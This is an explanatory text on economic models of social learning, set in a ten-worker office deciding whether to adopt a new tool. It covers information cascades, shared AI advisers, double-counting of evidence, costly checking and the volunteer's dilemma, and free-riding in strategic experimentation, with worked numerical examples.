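If the report is right less than 70% of the time, it is too weak to override Ann's own signal, so she and the next few workers still reveal what they know. The report also means they don't have to toss coins to break ties. Above 70%, no worker's signal can outweigh the report, so everyone follows it, and the group acts on only one piece of evidence however many people work there. Late workers are therefore slightly worse off with a report that is right 80% of the time than with one that is right 69% of the time.

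Better information helps the person who has it, but it also leads people to stop using their own evidence sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the principle of countervailing adjustment. They cite work by Le, Subramanian and Berry in which more precise online reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely. Overconfidence can make one less likely. If workers in Bob's position slightly overrated their own signals, they would follow them rather than toss a coin, and the office's long-run accuracy would rise from 75.3% to 84.5%.

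### A tool that keeps changing

Software vendors change their products, sometimes without telling anyone. In *Social learning in a changing world*, Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998) assumed that after each person chooses, there is a small chance d that a good option turns bad or a bad one turns good. Nobody sees the switch, but everyone knows it could happen.

Under these conditions no cascade lasts for ever. People in a cascade add no evidence, while the old evidence loses value with each possible switch, so the public belief drifts back towards 0.5. Eventually a worker's own signal is strong enough to matter again. If the tool changes quickly enough, the public belief never gets far enough from 0.5 for a cascade to start. One can form on a single choice only if d is below p(1 − p), which is 21% in the ten-worker office. A cascade can last for at most

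log[1 − 2p(1 − p)] / log(1 − 2d)

people. With signals right 70% of the time, that is 272 workers if the chance of a switch is one in a thousand, 26 if it is 1%, and 5 if it is 5%. Better private signals shorten it. At a 1% chance of a switch, signals that are right 90% of the time allow a cascade of no more than 9 people.

The same arithmetic explains why offices keep using outdated practices. Up to 26 workers in a row do what the first few did, even though the tool may have changed since and several of them may have noticed signs of the change. Moscarini and colleagues point out that none of these workers can tell whether the others have noticed.

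### Asking the same adviser

Colleagues who ask the same consultant or the same chatbot have only one signal between them, like the nine workers who attended the same sales demonstration. An observer often can't tell whether colleagues shared a source. Suppose Ann and Bob both favour the tool, each relying on one source that is right 70% of the time, and each independently has a 50% chance of having used a shared source. The observer should then put the probability that the tool is good at 0.79, between the 0.845 for two signals and the 0.70 for one.

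Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, built this uncertainty into the cascade model. Financial analysts decide in turn whether to recommend a stock, so the AI is an adviser rather than the technology being judged. Some analysts use their own evidence, others see the same AI forecast, and nobody can tell which analysts used the AI. Wang identifies two opposing effects. Analysts who use the same forecast tend to agree, which makes a run of identical recommendations more likely (the echo-herding effect). Later analysts know this, so they give such a run less weight and rely more on their own evidence (the echo-discount effect).

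Which effect wins depends on how accurate the AI is and how many people use it:

- If the AI is less accurate than an analyst's own evidence, its users start following the crowd before the others do, and its forecast never becomes public. When more than half of the analysts use it, wrong cascades are more likely than with no AI at all. When few do, and undecided analysts toss a coin, the discount effect wins and wrong cascades become less likely. If undecided analysts go by their own signals instead, any use of the AI makes things worse.
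- If the AI is much more accurate, the chance of a wrong cascade equals the AI's own error rate. For analysts who are right 70% of the time, this happens once the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time. An AI that is right 90% of the time leads the group to the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether one analyst in ten uses it or nine in ten. That is well below the 24.7% of the simple cascade model, but the analysts' own evidence no longer contributes anything.
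- In between, a better AI can make the group worse. With analysts right 70% of the time and one in ten using the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by about 3 percentage points at one level of accuracy and about 4 at another. The AI must then improve by roughly 4 or 5 points to make up the loss.

These results assume that everyone knows how accurate the AI is and how many people use it. Workers whose office has just started using a chatbot are unlikely to know either.

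*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI labels that rate the credibility of online posts. Users who judge a post one after another all see the label, so a count of their verdicts partly counts the label repeatedly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models an AI that gets its evidence from the people it advises, summarising their beliefs and feeding the summary back to them. The paper evaluates such a summary by whether it moves people's eventual consensus closer to or further from the average of all their original signals.

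### Counting the same evidence twice

Wang's analysts discount agreement correctly, which is hard to do. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 2010 model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which everyone, like the naive observer, takes each adoption as fresh evidence because they believe each predecessor acted only on a private signal.

This mistake is damaging even when choices are detailed enough to show exactly what each person believes. Suppose workers report their beliefs one at a time, starting with Ann. Bob combines Ann's signal with his own. Carol adds up Ann's report, Bob's report and her own signal, without realising that Bob's report already includes Ann's, so she counts Ann's signal twice. The fourth worker counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times, giving it as much weight as the other nine signals combined.

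The tenth worker therefore sides with Ann unless all nine others disagree with her, and even then the result is a tie. He is right about 70% of the time, but would be right 90% of the time if he counted all ten signals properly. He is also usually almost certain that he is right. A small piece of public news could end a simple cascade, but it won't sway people who believe they have a great deal of evidence.

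Overestimating how many people watch others also does harm. In a 2016 model by Aislinn Bohren, which the survey also covers, some people watch others and some go only by their own signals. If the watchers are roughly right about how many people are watching, they end up choosing correctly, because those who don't watch keep adding new evidence. If they underestimate that number, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they overestimate it, they dismiss almost every run of matching choices as copying, so a few dissenters can always overturn it and opinion never settles.

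People in experiments seem to double-count, but less than Eyster and Rabin's model predicts. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) compared groups whose members could see many earlier choices with groups whose members could see few. The groups that saw more had more rounds in which almost everyone was right and more in which almost everyone was wrong, as double-counting would produce. But participants went against their own signals only 36.8% as often as they would have if they had treated every earlier choice as independent evidence.

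## Who will check the tool if checking takes effort?

So far, every worker in the ten-worker office has received a signal about the tool without any effort. Suppose instead that each worker must check the tool herself, perhaps by spending an afternoon running it on old files. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and effort is measured in the same units. If a check takes 0.04 units of effort, a worker will do it only if it raises her chance of choosing correctly by more than four percentage points. Each worker chooses once, so the example leaves out whatever people learn by using a tool repeatedly.

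### One check, then none

Ann, who chooses first, is right 50% of the time if she guesses and 70% of the time if she checks. Checking gains her 0.20, so she checks if the effort it takes is worth less than that.

Bob sees Ann adopt the tool. He knows that she had good reason to check, so he puts the probability that the tool is good at 0.70. If he checks as well, he gets a favourable result 58% of the time, which raises his belief to 0.845. The other 42% of the time he gets an unfavourable result, which lowers it to 0.50, where adopting is still as good as rejecting. His chance of being right is therefore 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.50, or 0.70. Copying Ann without checking gives him the same chance, so he won't check if it takes any effort. Carol knows that Bob learned nothing new, so she copies too, and so does everyone after her.

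This example comes from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Everyone in the office now relies on Ann's single signal, so each worker is right 70% of the time, compared with about 75% in a long queue with free signals. The chance that all ten workers are wrong rises from 19.5% with free signals to 30%. When Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker ran a similar game in the laboratory, players bought more signals than the theory predicts.

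The value of a check depends on how sure the worker already is. If she thinks the tool is good with probability b, and b is at least 0.5, she is right with probability b if she doesn't check and 0.7 if she checks and follows the result. Checking raises her chance of being right by 0.7 − b, and it gains her nothing once b reaches 0.7. So an office that starts out 80% sure the tool is good will adopt it without anyone checking.

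Doubt about the tool makes checking worthwhile again. If an outside laboratory publishes an unfavourable report that is right only 57% of the time, the public belief that the tool can be trusted falls from 0.70 to 0.64. The next worker then gains 0.06 from checking and will do so if the effort is equivalent to 0.04.

### If Ann can keep checking

A second check is useless to Bob only because he can't follow it with a third. If he could, two unfavourable results in a row would turn him against the tool, so he would start checking if each check took little enough effort. But Ann could also have checked more than once. The table shows how long she continues if she can check as often as she likes and decides after each result whether to check again.

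| Price of one check | Ann stops when one side leads by | Checks she does on average | How often everyone is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.04 | 2 | 3.4 | 84.5% |
| 0.02 | 3 | 6.4 | 92.7% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 9.3 | 96.7% |

Bob still doesn't check at any of these levels of effort. Ann stopped when another check was no longer worth the effort to her. Bob can work out from her choice how sure she was, and because he has the same stakes and a check takes him the same effort, another check isn't worth it to him either.

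The office is much more accurate when checks take little effort, but Ann still stops too early. When each check takes effort worth 0.04, she stops once one side leads by two, because she does all the checking and counts only her own benefit. If the ten workers shared the effort and the results, they would do best to continue until one side led by five. That would take about twelve checks, or effort worth roughly 0.05 per worker, and everyone would be right 98.6% of the time.

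The office does better when checking takes some workers less effort than others and everyone knows how much it takes each of them. Suppose a check takes Ann 0.10 in effort and Bob 0.02. Ann stops after one check. Bob continues from her result until favorable or unfavorable results lead by three, and everyone after him is right 92.7% of the time. The office ends up as accurate as the worker who can check with the least effort would be alone.

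### When everyone chooses at once

When a tool reaches a whole office on the same day, there may be no one like Ann whom everyone else can wait for. Suppose the ten workers must each decide, without consulting each other, whether to run one standard test. The test gives the same result whoever runs it, and everyone hears the result. No manager can dismiss anyone for skipping the test.

The sociologist Diekmann (1985) used this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* to study how groups can fail to produce something that one volunteer could provide. Let v be the value of the result to each worker, c the effort of running the test and N the number of workers. If c is more than v, nobody runs the test, for the same reason that Bob and Sally did not build their radio station. When c is less than v, a worker would run the test herself if she knew that nobody else would, but she would rather that somebody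 else did.

One stable outcome is that one worker runs the test and nine don't, but without talking they can't settle who that should be. The only stable outcome in which they all behave alike is for each to leave it to chance. Let q be the probability that a given worker skips the test. If she runs it, she gets v − c for certain. If she skips it, she gets v unless all the others skip it too, so on average she gets v(1 − q^(N−1)). She is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, which gives

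q^(N−1) = c/v

The probability that nobody runs the test is q^N, and therefore

P(nobody checks) = (c/v)^(N/(N−1))

In the ten-worker office, the test raises everyone's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7, so v is 0.20. If it costs 0.04, c/v is 0.2.

| Workers | Chance that a given worker checks | Chance that nobody checks | Value of one check to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 0.6 |
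| 10 | 16% | 17% | 2 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% | 20 |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises towards 20%. Whatever the group's size, a worker is willing to leave her own choice to chance only if there is a 20% risk that all her colleagues skip the test. In a larger group, she is also more likely to skip it herself. For a hundred workers, the test's combined benefit is worth 500 times the effort it takes, but about one time in five nobody runs it.

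Workers also waste effort. In the ten-worker office, two or more people run the same test about half the time, and the average number of checks is about 1.6 whatever the size of the group. Each worker's expected gain is v − c, or 0.16, the same as if she always ran the test herself, so having nine colleagues who might run it makes her no better off.

Diekmann considered whether "superrational" players, who choose the rule that would be best if everyone followed it, could escape the dilemma. In the ten-worker office, each would then run the test with probability 35%, and the chance that nobody did would fall to 1.3%. But a worker who expected this of her colleagues would be 98% sure that one of them would run the test, so she would do better to skip it. Diekmann concluded that rational players have a definite answer about what to do only if they can talk freely.

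Large groups sometimes overcome the free-rider problem, and *Let George Do It* notes that examples are easy to find. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), in *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*, tested the prediction on an online labour market. They hired more than 2,000 people to rate comments from a web forum, then told them their team needed one volunteer to rate more comments as a check on data quality. If anyone in the team volunteered, each member got a bonus of 0.90 euros. The teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, and nobody could see whether a colleague had already volunteered.

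Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered in teams of every size. More people volunteered when their bonus depended only on their own work, so incentives did matter. But workers who thought a colleague would probably volunteer were more likely to do so themselves, the opposite of what free-riding predicts. The researchers suggest that people did not want to look selfish to themselves or their employer. At these rates, a team of three has no volunteer about one time in ten, while a team of 30 almost always has one. In a team of 300, about 150 people do a job that needs only one, so larger teams in this setting were safer but wasted more effort. However, the employer asked each worker directly, whereas in many offices nobody asks anyone to check.

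### Information that could change a choice

Bob refuses to check because information is worth acquiring only if it could change what a person does. Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, traces this principle through the work of David Blackwell and Kenneth Arrow, who credited it to Jacob Marschak. The principle's consequences depend on how finely people can adjust their choices.

Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, studied people who can put any amount of effort into gathering information. In a workplace version, workers estimate how many errors the tool makes and use the estimate to decide how long to spend proofreading. The loss from a bad estimate is the square of the difference between the estimate and the true number. Precision is one divided by the variance of that difference, so doubling the precision halves the expected loss.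 If what everybody already knows has precision τ and a worker adds precision r by checking, her expected loss is 1/(τ + r).

The first small amount of precision she adds reduces this loss at a rate of 1/τ². Let C′(0) be the cost of that first small amount, per unit of precision. She will check only if 1/τ² is greater than C′(0), so checking stops for good once

τ ≥ 1/√C′(0)

If the marginal cost of the first bit of precision, C′(0), is 0.01, workers stop checking before public precision gets much above 10. If C′(0) is 0.0001, the threshold for stopping is 100. Learning continues without limit only if C′(0) is zero, meaning that the cost per unit of precision approaches zero as checks get smaller.

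Even then learning is slow. In this model, each generation sees only a noisy average of earlier estimates, and the better that average is, the less the next generation adds to it. In Vives (2009), *Learning from others and herding*, the precision of public information grows with the cube root of time if people get their signals free, so the elapsed time must grow eightfold for precision to double. If people choose how much to check and the cost rises with the square of precision, the elapsed time must grow 128-fold. Burguet and Vives also found that people gather less information than would be best for everyone, because they ignore its value to those who come later.

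Most workers have a coarser choice, which is to adopt a new tool or reject it. Someone who is 90% sure that the tool is good would adopt it, and would also do so at 85% or 95%, so a check that moves her belief by only a few points is worthless to her. Ali calls a decision problem responsive if any change in belief changes the best choice, as in the proofreading example. He proved that in such problems a group eventually learns the truth if and only if, for any amount of effort above zero, however small, some people can get an informative signal with less. When workers can only adopt or reject, some people must also be able to get, with as little effort, evidence strong enough to overturn the consensus, however strong it has become.

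A check that takes little effort can meet this condition even if it seldom produces strong evidence. In one of Ali's examples, the checks nearly always give weak results but occasionally give a nearly conclusive one. Checks that can give more conclusive results do so less often but also take less effort, which is enough for the group to learn the truth.

If every check takes at least some fixed amount of effort, the group always stops short of certainty. A worker who is 97% sure gains at most 0.03 from a perfect check, so she won't run one that takes 0.04 worth of effort. In the ten-worker office, checks that take this much effort therefore stop by the time belief reaches 0.96, and a group that stops at 0.96 is wrong one time in 25.

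Free-riding explains only part of this error. Ali compared the group with a planner who chooses for everyone and gives somewhat less weight to later choices. If every check takes some minimum effort, the planner also stops checking before reaching certainty. The planner and the group differ most when weak evidence takes no effort to collect and strong evidence takes a lot. The planner would keep collecting weak evidence until it revealed the truth, whereas individuals stop using it once no single piece could change their choice.

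Financial markets have a version of this problem. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out that if prices revealed everything informed traders knew, nobody would pay to become informed, and prices would then have nothing to reveal. But if nobody were informed, someone could profit by becoming informed. They concluded that when information is costly, prices can reveal only part of it, because traders who pay for information must get something in return.

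### Colleagues with different costs

Mueller-Frank and Pai (2016), in *Social Learning with Costly Search*, asked whether a few people who find checking easy are enough to keep a group from settling on the wrong option. In their model, people choose in turn among several options. Each person can test an option to learn exactly how good it is, and only she knows how much effort testing takes her.

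Suppose two rival tools, A and B, are each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1. Each worker can test one tool without effort. Testing the other takes effort, which varies between workers and is measured on the same scale as quality. The first worker tests A and finds that its quality is 0.5. B would be better half the time, by 0.25 on average, so testing it is worth 0.125 to her, and she does it if the effort is less than that. If she ends up using A, the second worker tests A first, since her choice counts in its favour, and finds the same quality. But testing B is worth less to him, because she may already have tested B and found it worse. Mueller-Frank and Pai explain in a 2013 working paper that the most effort workers will put into testing an alternative falls with each further person who chooses the same option.

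When everyone has chosen A, the value of testing B is 0.125 times the probability that nobody has tested it. If the effort of testing is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 0.25, the chance that none of the first n workers has tested B is 1/(n + 1), or 9% after ten workers and 1% after a hundred. It goes to zero because the next worker may always find testing easy enough to do. If the effort starts at 0.025 instead, workers stop testing B once they think the probability that nobody has tested it is 0.025/0.125, or 20%. In one in five of the groups that stay with A for ever, nobody ever tests B.

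This is the same calculation as in the volunteer's dilemma, where a worker also compares the effort of a check with its value times the chance that nobody else does one. Mueller-Frank and Pai proved that late choosers almost always find the best option if and only if the effort of checking can be arbitrarily close to zero for some people. The number of people who find checking easy matters less than this condition. In a small office, though, the number matters a good deal, because a lone enthusiast among ten workers may choose before there is any mistake to correct and never get the chance to help.

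A small cost of looking at colleagues' choices can have the opposite effect. Suppose that signals are free again, but seeing everyone else's choices costs 0.10. In the ten-worker office, the first four workers don't think this is worth paying, so each follows her own signal. The fifth would raise her accuracy from 70% to 83.7% by looking, so she pays, and so does everyone after her. These later workers are right at least 83.7% of the time, compared with about 75% if looking is free. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the early workers in such cases as sacrificial lambs.

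### Curiosity, different tasks and the wish to stand out

Some people would check a tool even if the result could not change their choice, because they enjoy finding out how it works. Ali mentions theories in which information has value in itself, and under these theories Bob's reason for not checking no longer applies. But if everyone in the office were curious, the outcome would be the same as when checking takes no effort, and the crowd would still be right only about 75% of the time.

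A curious worker's check can be more useful when everyone else is copying. Suppose Dan checks the tool for fun and gets an unfavourable result, which leaves his belief in it at 0.50. If he then rejects the tool, his colleagues can infer that he checked it, because a worker who was only copying would have accepted it. The public belief falls to 0.50, and the next worker again has 0.20 to gain from a check. But if Dan goes along with the others despite his doubts and doesn't mention his result, his colleagues learn nothing from his check.

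Differences between tasks also give workers a reason to check. If, as before, the tool performs alike on two workers' tasks only half the time, Ann's favourable result leaves Bob's belief at 0.60, and a check on his own task is worth 0.10 to him. But this incentive shrinks quickly as results accumulate. Suppose each task has a 71% chance of being typical of the office, so that any two are both typical about half the time. If Bob's result agrees with Ann's, Carol's belief is 0.685, and a check is worth only 0.015 to her. If checking takes effort equivalent to 0.04, she copies them instead.

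Bobkova and Mass (2023), in *Two-Dimensional Information Acquisition in Social Learning*, found that differences between people's tasks can draw effort away from the question they share. Each person in their model has a free but limited capacity for learning, which she divides between a common question, such as how good the tool is in general, and a question of her own, such as how well it suits her work. As the group learns more about the common question, each person devotes less of her capacity to it. Eventually everyone studies only their own question, unless learning a little about the common question takes nothing away from learning about their own.

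Suppose the two questions matter equally, people start with a precision of 1 on each, and each person can add one unit of precision, split between the two as she likes. Shared precision on the common question then rises from 1 towards 2 and no further, because at 2 a little more effort on the common question is worth no more to a person than the same effort on her own question. Learning stops at the same point even if everyone can see everyone else's signals, so better communication would only get the group there sooner.

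The order in which people choose can matter too. In one of their examples, everybody except one person puts a weight of 0.6 on their own question. She puts 0.2 on hers, so she cares mostly about the common one. If she goes first, she uses her whole budget on the common question, shared precision rises to 2, and nobody else adds to it. If she goes second, the person before her also contributes a little, and shared precision reaches 2.2.

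A wish to stand out can also restart checking. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, modelled people who gain from making the less popular choice, such as analysts whose recommendations attract more attention if they differ from everyone else's. When a choice becomes popular, it appeals less to these people, so a worker who was content to copy others can become undecided again. A check is worth most to someone who is undecided, because either result could settle her choice.

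Suppose a worker in the ten-worker office incurs a penalty of 0.2 for making the same choice as everyone before them, and a smaller penalty for a less popular choice. After Ann adopts the tool, Bob still leans towards adopting it, but an unfavourable check would now make him reject it. The check is worth 0.084 to him, instead of nothing without the penalty. This exceeds the 0.04 of effort it takes, so he checks, and Carol can learn from his choice. If the penalty is 1 instead of 0.2, Bob rejects the tool whatever a check would show, so he doesn't check, and Carol learns nothing about the tool from his rejection.

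Ivanik and Lukyanov also found that the wish to stand out can't keep a group checking forever if each check has a fixed cost. The expected number of checks is at most the variance of the initial belief divided by the square of that cost. With an even prior the variance is 0.25, so at a cost of 0.04 the expected number is at most about 156, however many workers there are. Checking can stop much sooner if popularity depends too heavily on the latest choice. In one of their examples, checks have no fixed cost, but nobody after the first person finds one worth doing, and people alternate between the two choices forever without learning anything.

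## Why do groups stop trying a tool too soon?

Workers often learn about a tool by using it for weeks or months, and they can drop it at any time. If they can see each other's results, a worker who keeps using a doubtful tool risks poor results to produce evidence that her colleagues can use without taking the same risk. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, worked out when such a group gives up. In this literature, a bandit is a choice between options with random payoffs, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

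### A tool that has not paid off yet

Suppose a sales team can find clients the old way, which earns a steady income s, or with a new tool. A bad tool never earns anything. A good one occasionally brings in a large contract and earns g on average, which is more than s. The first contract, called a breakthrough, proves that the tool is good, and everyone uses it from then on. Until then, nobody can tell whether the tool is bad or is good but hasn't produced a contract yet.

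Everyone sees who uses the tool and with what result, so the team shares one belief, b, that the tool is good. The belief falls for as long as nothing happens. If a good tool produces breakthroughs at a rate λ per unit of time in use, the odds rule becomes

odds after T units of trial without a breakthrough = odds before × e^(−λT)

T is the total time all workers have spent trying the tool, so the belief falls three times as fast when three workers use it at once as when one does.

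The numbers here come from the laboratory version of the model in *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021). The belief that the tool is good starts at 0.5, s is 10 and g is 25. A good tool produces one breakthrough per 100 units of use on average, so λ is 1/100. The discount rate r, which measures how much less people value later income, is 1/120. This is equivalent to a 1-in-120 chance per unit of time that the opportunity ends. After 41 units of use without a breakthrough the belief is 0.4, and after 100 units it is 0.27.

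### The cut-off belief

Using the tool at belief b earns gb on average, so a worker gives up s − gb per unit of time by trying it. In return she has a chance λb per unit of time of a breakthrough, which would raise her income by g − s from then on. At a discount rate r, that increase is worth (g − s)/r. A worker on her own should therefore stop when

s − gb = λb(g − s)/r

With these numbers, both sides equal 4.19 at a belief of 0.2326, which is her cut-off belief.

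If N workers act as one and share what they earn, a breakthrough by any of them helps all N. The right-hand side is then N times as large, and the cut-off is

b*(N) = rs / [rg + Nλ(g − s)]

The numerator, rs, reflects the income from the old way, and a higher s makes people stop sooner. The term rg reflects what a good tool earns while they try it. The last term, Nλ(g − s), is the value of learning. Without it the cut-off would be s/g, or 0.4, the same as for somebody who cared only about today's income. Learning is worth more when breakthroughs come faster, when a good tool is much better than the old way, and when more people can use the result. More impatient people, who have a higher r, give the value of learning less weight.

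| Workers acting as one | Cut-off belief | Total trial time before they give up | Chance that they drop a good tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 119.4 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.164 | 162.9 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.127 | 193.2 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.049 | 297.0 | 5% |

Hoelzemann and Klein report lower cut-offs of 0.1031 for the pair and 0.0535 for the trio, with trial times of 216.4 and 287.4. These figures do not follow from the formula in their paper, but they match what it would give with N squared in place of N. The single-person figures are correct.

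Even ten workers who cooperate perfectly will drop a good tool one time in twenty. They are right to stop, because they would lose more by trying the tool for longer than the remaining chance of a breakthrough is worth.

### What happens when each decides for herself

Suppose a team of three workers has come to believe there is only a 20% chance that a new tool can be trusted. Another unit of trial costs the worker who does it 5 in lost income. The chance of a breakthrough is worth 3.6 to her and to each of her two colleagues, or 10.8 in all. The team would gain if someone kept trying the tool, but no one does, because each worker would lose more than she would gain.

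Keller and colleagues assume that people act only on their current belief about the tool, not on who did what earlier. They found one stable outcome in which everyone behaves alike. In it, a group of any size gives up when its belief that the tool is good falls to 0.2326, the same cut-off as for one person working alone. The total trial time is therefore 119.4 units whether the team has one member or a hundred. That is 73% of the testing that would be worthwhile for a pair, 62% for a trio and 40% for a team of ten. All of them drop a good tool up to 30% of the time.

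They also slow down long before that point. In an earlier draft, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) worked out how much time each person gives to the tool as the belief falls. With the numbers used here, a pair uses it full-time only while the belief is above 0.354, and ten workers only while it is above 0.392. Below that, each worker tries the tool just enough that the others do equally well by trying it or free-riding. At a belief of 0.30, the trials of any worker's colleagues must add up to 16% of one person's working time, however many colleagues there are.

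| Workers | Share of time each gives to the tool at a belief of 0.30 | Total, in full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.18 |

At this belief, ten workers together learn less than a fifth as fast as one worker alone. They learn faster at the start, when the tool still looks promising enough for all of them to use it. But near the cut-off, their trials dwindle so quickly that the belief never quite reaches 0.2326, and they never formally give up.

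Workers can do better by taking turns, with one trying the tool while the others watch. If they swap a limited number of times, the total amount of testing is still 119.4 units, because somebody has to go last, and that person has no reason to continue past the point where she would stop on her own. But the testing goes faster, especially if they share the unpleasant part equally. Leaving all the late testing to one enthusiast is not stable, because her colleague, who sees the results without doing the testing, has more to gain from further use of the tool. At some point he would use it whatever she did, and she could then stop.

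In theory, workers can do nearly all the worthwhile testing of a tool if they take turns endlessly, with the turns getting shorter and shorter, because nobody ever goes last. This works only if they can change their minds at any instant, rather than at fixed moments such as the start of each day.

### Encouraging the others

A worker might have a selfish reason to test beyond her own cut-off. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) modelled people whose results arrive in a continuous, noisy stream, with both good and bad news coming in small amounts. If a worker's trial goes well, her colleagues become more hopeful and try the tool more, and she learns from their trials. They called this the encouragement effect. It reduces free-riding but does not eliminate it.

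The effect exists only if a worker's trial makes her colleagues more likely to use the tool later and she learns something from their later use. The second condition fails in the sales team. Only a breakthrough can revive her colleagues' interest, and she learns all there is to know from the breakthrough itself. She learns nothing more from what they do afterwards, so she stops at the point where she would have stopped alone.

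The encouragement effect returns if bad tools also occasionally succeed, because one success then only suggests that the tool is good. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) gives an example with five people in which a bad tool succeeds a fifth as often as a good one. One person alone would stop when their belief that the tool is good fell to 0.455. Five people who all behave alike, and look only at the current belief, would stop at 0.450, so the effect is real but very small here. If they cooperated, they would continue to 0.270.

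### Can a group keep itself going?

Hörner and colleagues argue that the results in which groups stop too soon depend on the assumption that people ignore how others behaved in the past. Suppose instead that the workers share an understanding that everyone uses the tool while their belief in it is above the group's cut-off, and that if anyone skips her share, everyone else stops too.

The threat to stop is credible because, at beliefs between the group's cut-off and the single-person one, nobody wants to use the tool alone. If the others stop, the worker who skipped will stop too, so her choice decides whether the whole group continues. By trying the tool, she gives up one person's income and gets information from everybody's trials, which is the same trade-off that a group acting as one would face.

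Whether the understanding holds depends on how news arrives:

- If results come as a noisy stream, as in Bolton and Harris's model, each piece of news moves the belief only slightly. The threat still works after good news, and the group can do all the worthwhile testing.
- If successes are only hints, one success makes the belief jump. Should it jump past the single-person cut-off, the worker who skipped will want to use the tool whatever her colleagues do, and the threat loses some of its force. In the five-person example, a success at 0.270 lifts the belief to 0.65, well above 0.455. The best the group can then do is stop at 0.399, which is better than 0.450 but far from 0.270.
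- If a single breakthrough settles the matter, there is nothing left to threaten. Everyone will use a proven tool for ever, including the worker who skipped, and so the group still stops at the single-person cut-off.

An understanding that everyone will keep trying the tool can make the sales team faster but not more thorough. A team of three could complete its 119.4 units of trials in about 40 units of time, instead of trying the tool less and less forever. It would still drop a good tool 30% of the time.

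A larger group can help when a success is only a hint that the tool is good, although free-riding usually gets worse as a group grows. Hörner and colleagues found that, for given success rates, a large enough group can reach full efficiency, because a worker who skips her share of the trials loses more when more people would stop in response. The result assumes that everyone can see who is using the tool and that they reconsider their choices very often. In a large office where nobody notices who has stopped trying the tool, a worker could skip her share without setting off any response.

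### Tools that fail now and then

Many tools work from the first day, but users can't be sure that nothing will go badly wrong. A filing program might handle thousands of documents and then lose one that matters. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies this case, using the example of the lithium-ion aircraft battery, which is lighter than the older nickel–cadmium kind. After investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

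In the simplest model, a good tool never fails and a bad one fails at random, so one failure proves that the tool is bad. Each day without a failure makes people more confident in the tool. A group that has started to use it therefore has no reason to stop until it fails, and then everyone should stop immediately. Free-riding causes harm at the beginning, when a group may not try a tool that deserves a trial.

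Suppose the old way costs 2 per unit of time, a failure costs 8, a bad tool fails once per unit of time on average, and r is 1. Someone who looked only at today's costs would need a belief of at least 0.75 to use the tool. But a worker can limit her losses by quitting after the first failure, so using the tool until it fails is equivalent to a steady cost of 5(1 − b), which is below 2 if b is above 0.60. If two workers share the cost of failures and both quit after the first, the equivalent steady cost is 4(1 − b), so they should start at a belief of 0.50.

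| Workers | Should start above | Do start above | Use it full-time above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The last two columns assume that everyone behaves alike and looks only at the current belief about the tool. Unlike the sales team, a pair will try a tool that neither would try alone, because the encouragement effect returns. One worker's quiet spell suggests that the tool is good, which makes the other more willing to use it. Because the quiet spell doesn't prove that the tool is good, the first worker can still learn from the other's experience.

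The hint gets people to start trying the tool, but only slowly. At a belief of 0.55, each member of the pair gives it less than 3% of her time, while a cooperating pair would use it full-time. A group of ten should start at a belief of 0.21 but doesn't start until 0.50, so it leaves a much wider range of tools untried than a pair does. Once the belief is high enough for everyone to use the tool full-time, free-riding disappears and the group uses the tool as much as it should.

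Free-riding can also backfire. Keller and Rady describe a pair in which one worker tests the tool while confidence in it is low, and the other takes over once confidence has risen. The worker who waited ends up worse off than the one who went first. He learns from her tests for free at first, but he uses that information only to take over the testing, and then she learns from his tests for free.

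If good tools also fail occasionally, one failure no longer proves that a tool is bad, and people may keep trying it. Keller and Rady found the same general pattern in that case, with groups starting sooner than one person would but later than they should.

### Waiting for somebody else to go first

A worker may put off a choice that is hard to reverse, such as moving all her records into a new system, until she sees whether others commit. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies people who each have some private information and choose when to invest. Investing reveals what a person knows, so everyone would like the others to go first, but waiting reduces the payoff.

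In an example set in the ten-worker office, where signals are right 70% of the time, a worker can adopt the tool today or in a month. She can't reverse adoption, and she sees only who has adopted. She gains 1 from a good tool and loses 1 from a bad one, and waiting reduces whatever she would have gained by a tenth. With a favourable signal, she expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if she adopts today. She would do better to wait and count the adopters if all her colleagues with favourable signals were going to adopt today, but waiting would teach her nothing if none of them were.

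When all workers follow the same rule, the stable outcome is that each worker with a favourable signal adopts today with probability 0.30. If the tool is good, about two workers adopt today on average, but 9% of the time nobody does. The workers with favourable signals then take the lack of adopters as bad news, their belief that the tool is good falls to 0.40, and the whole office gives up on a good tool that most of them privately favoured.

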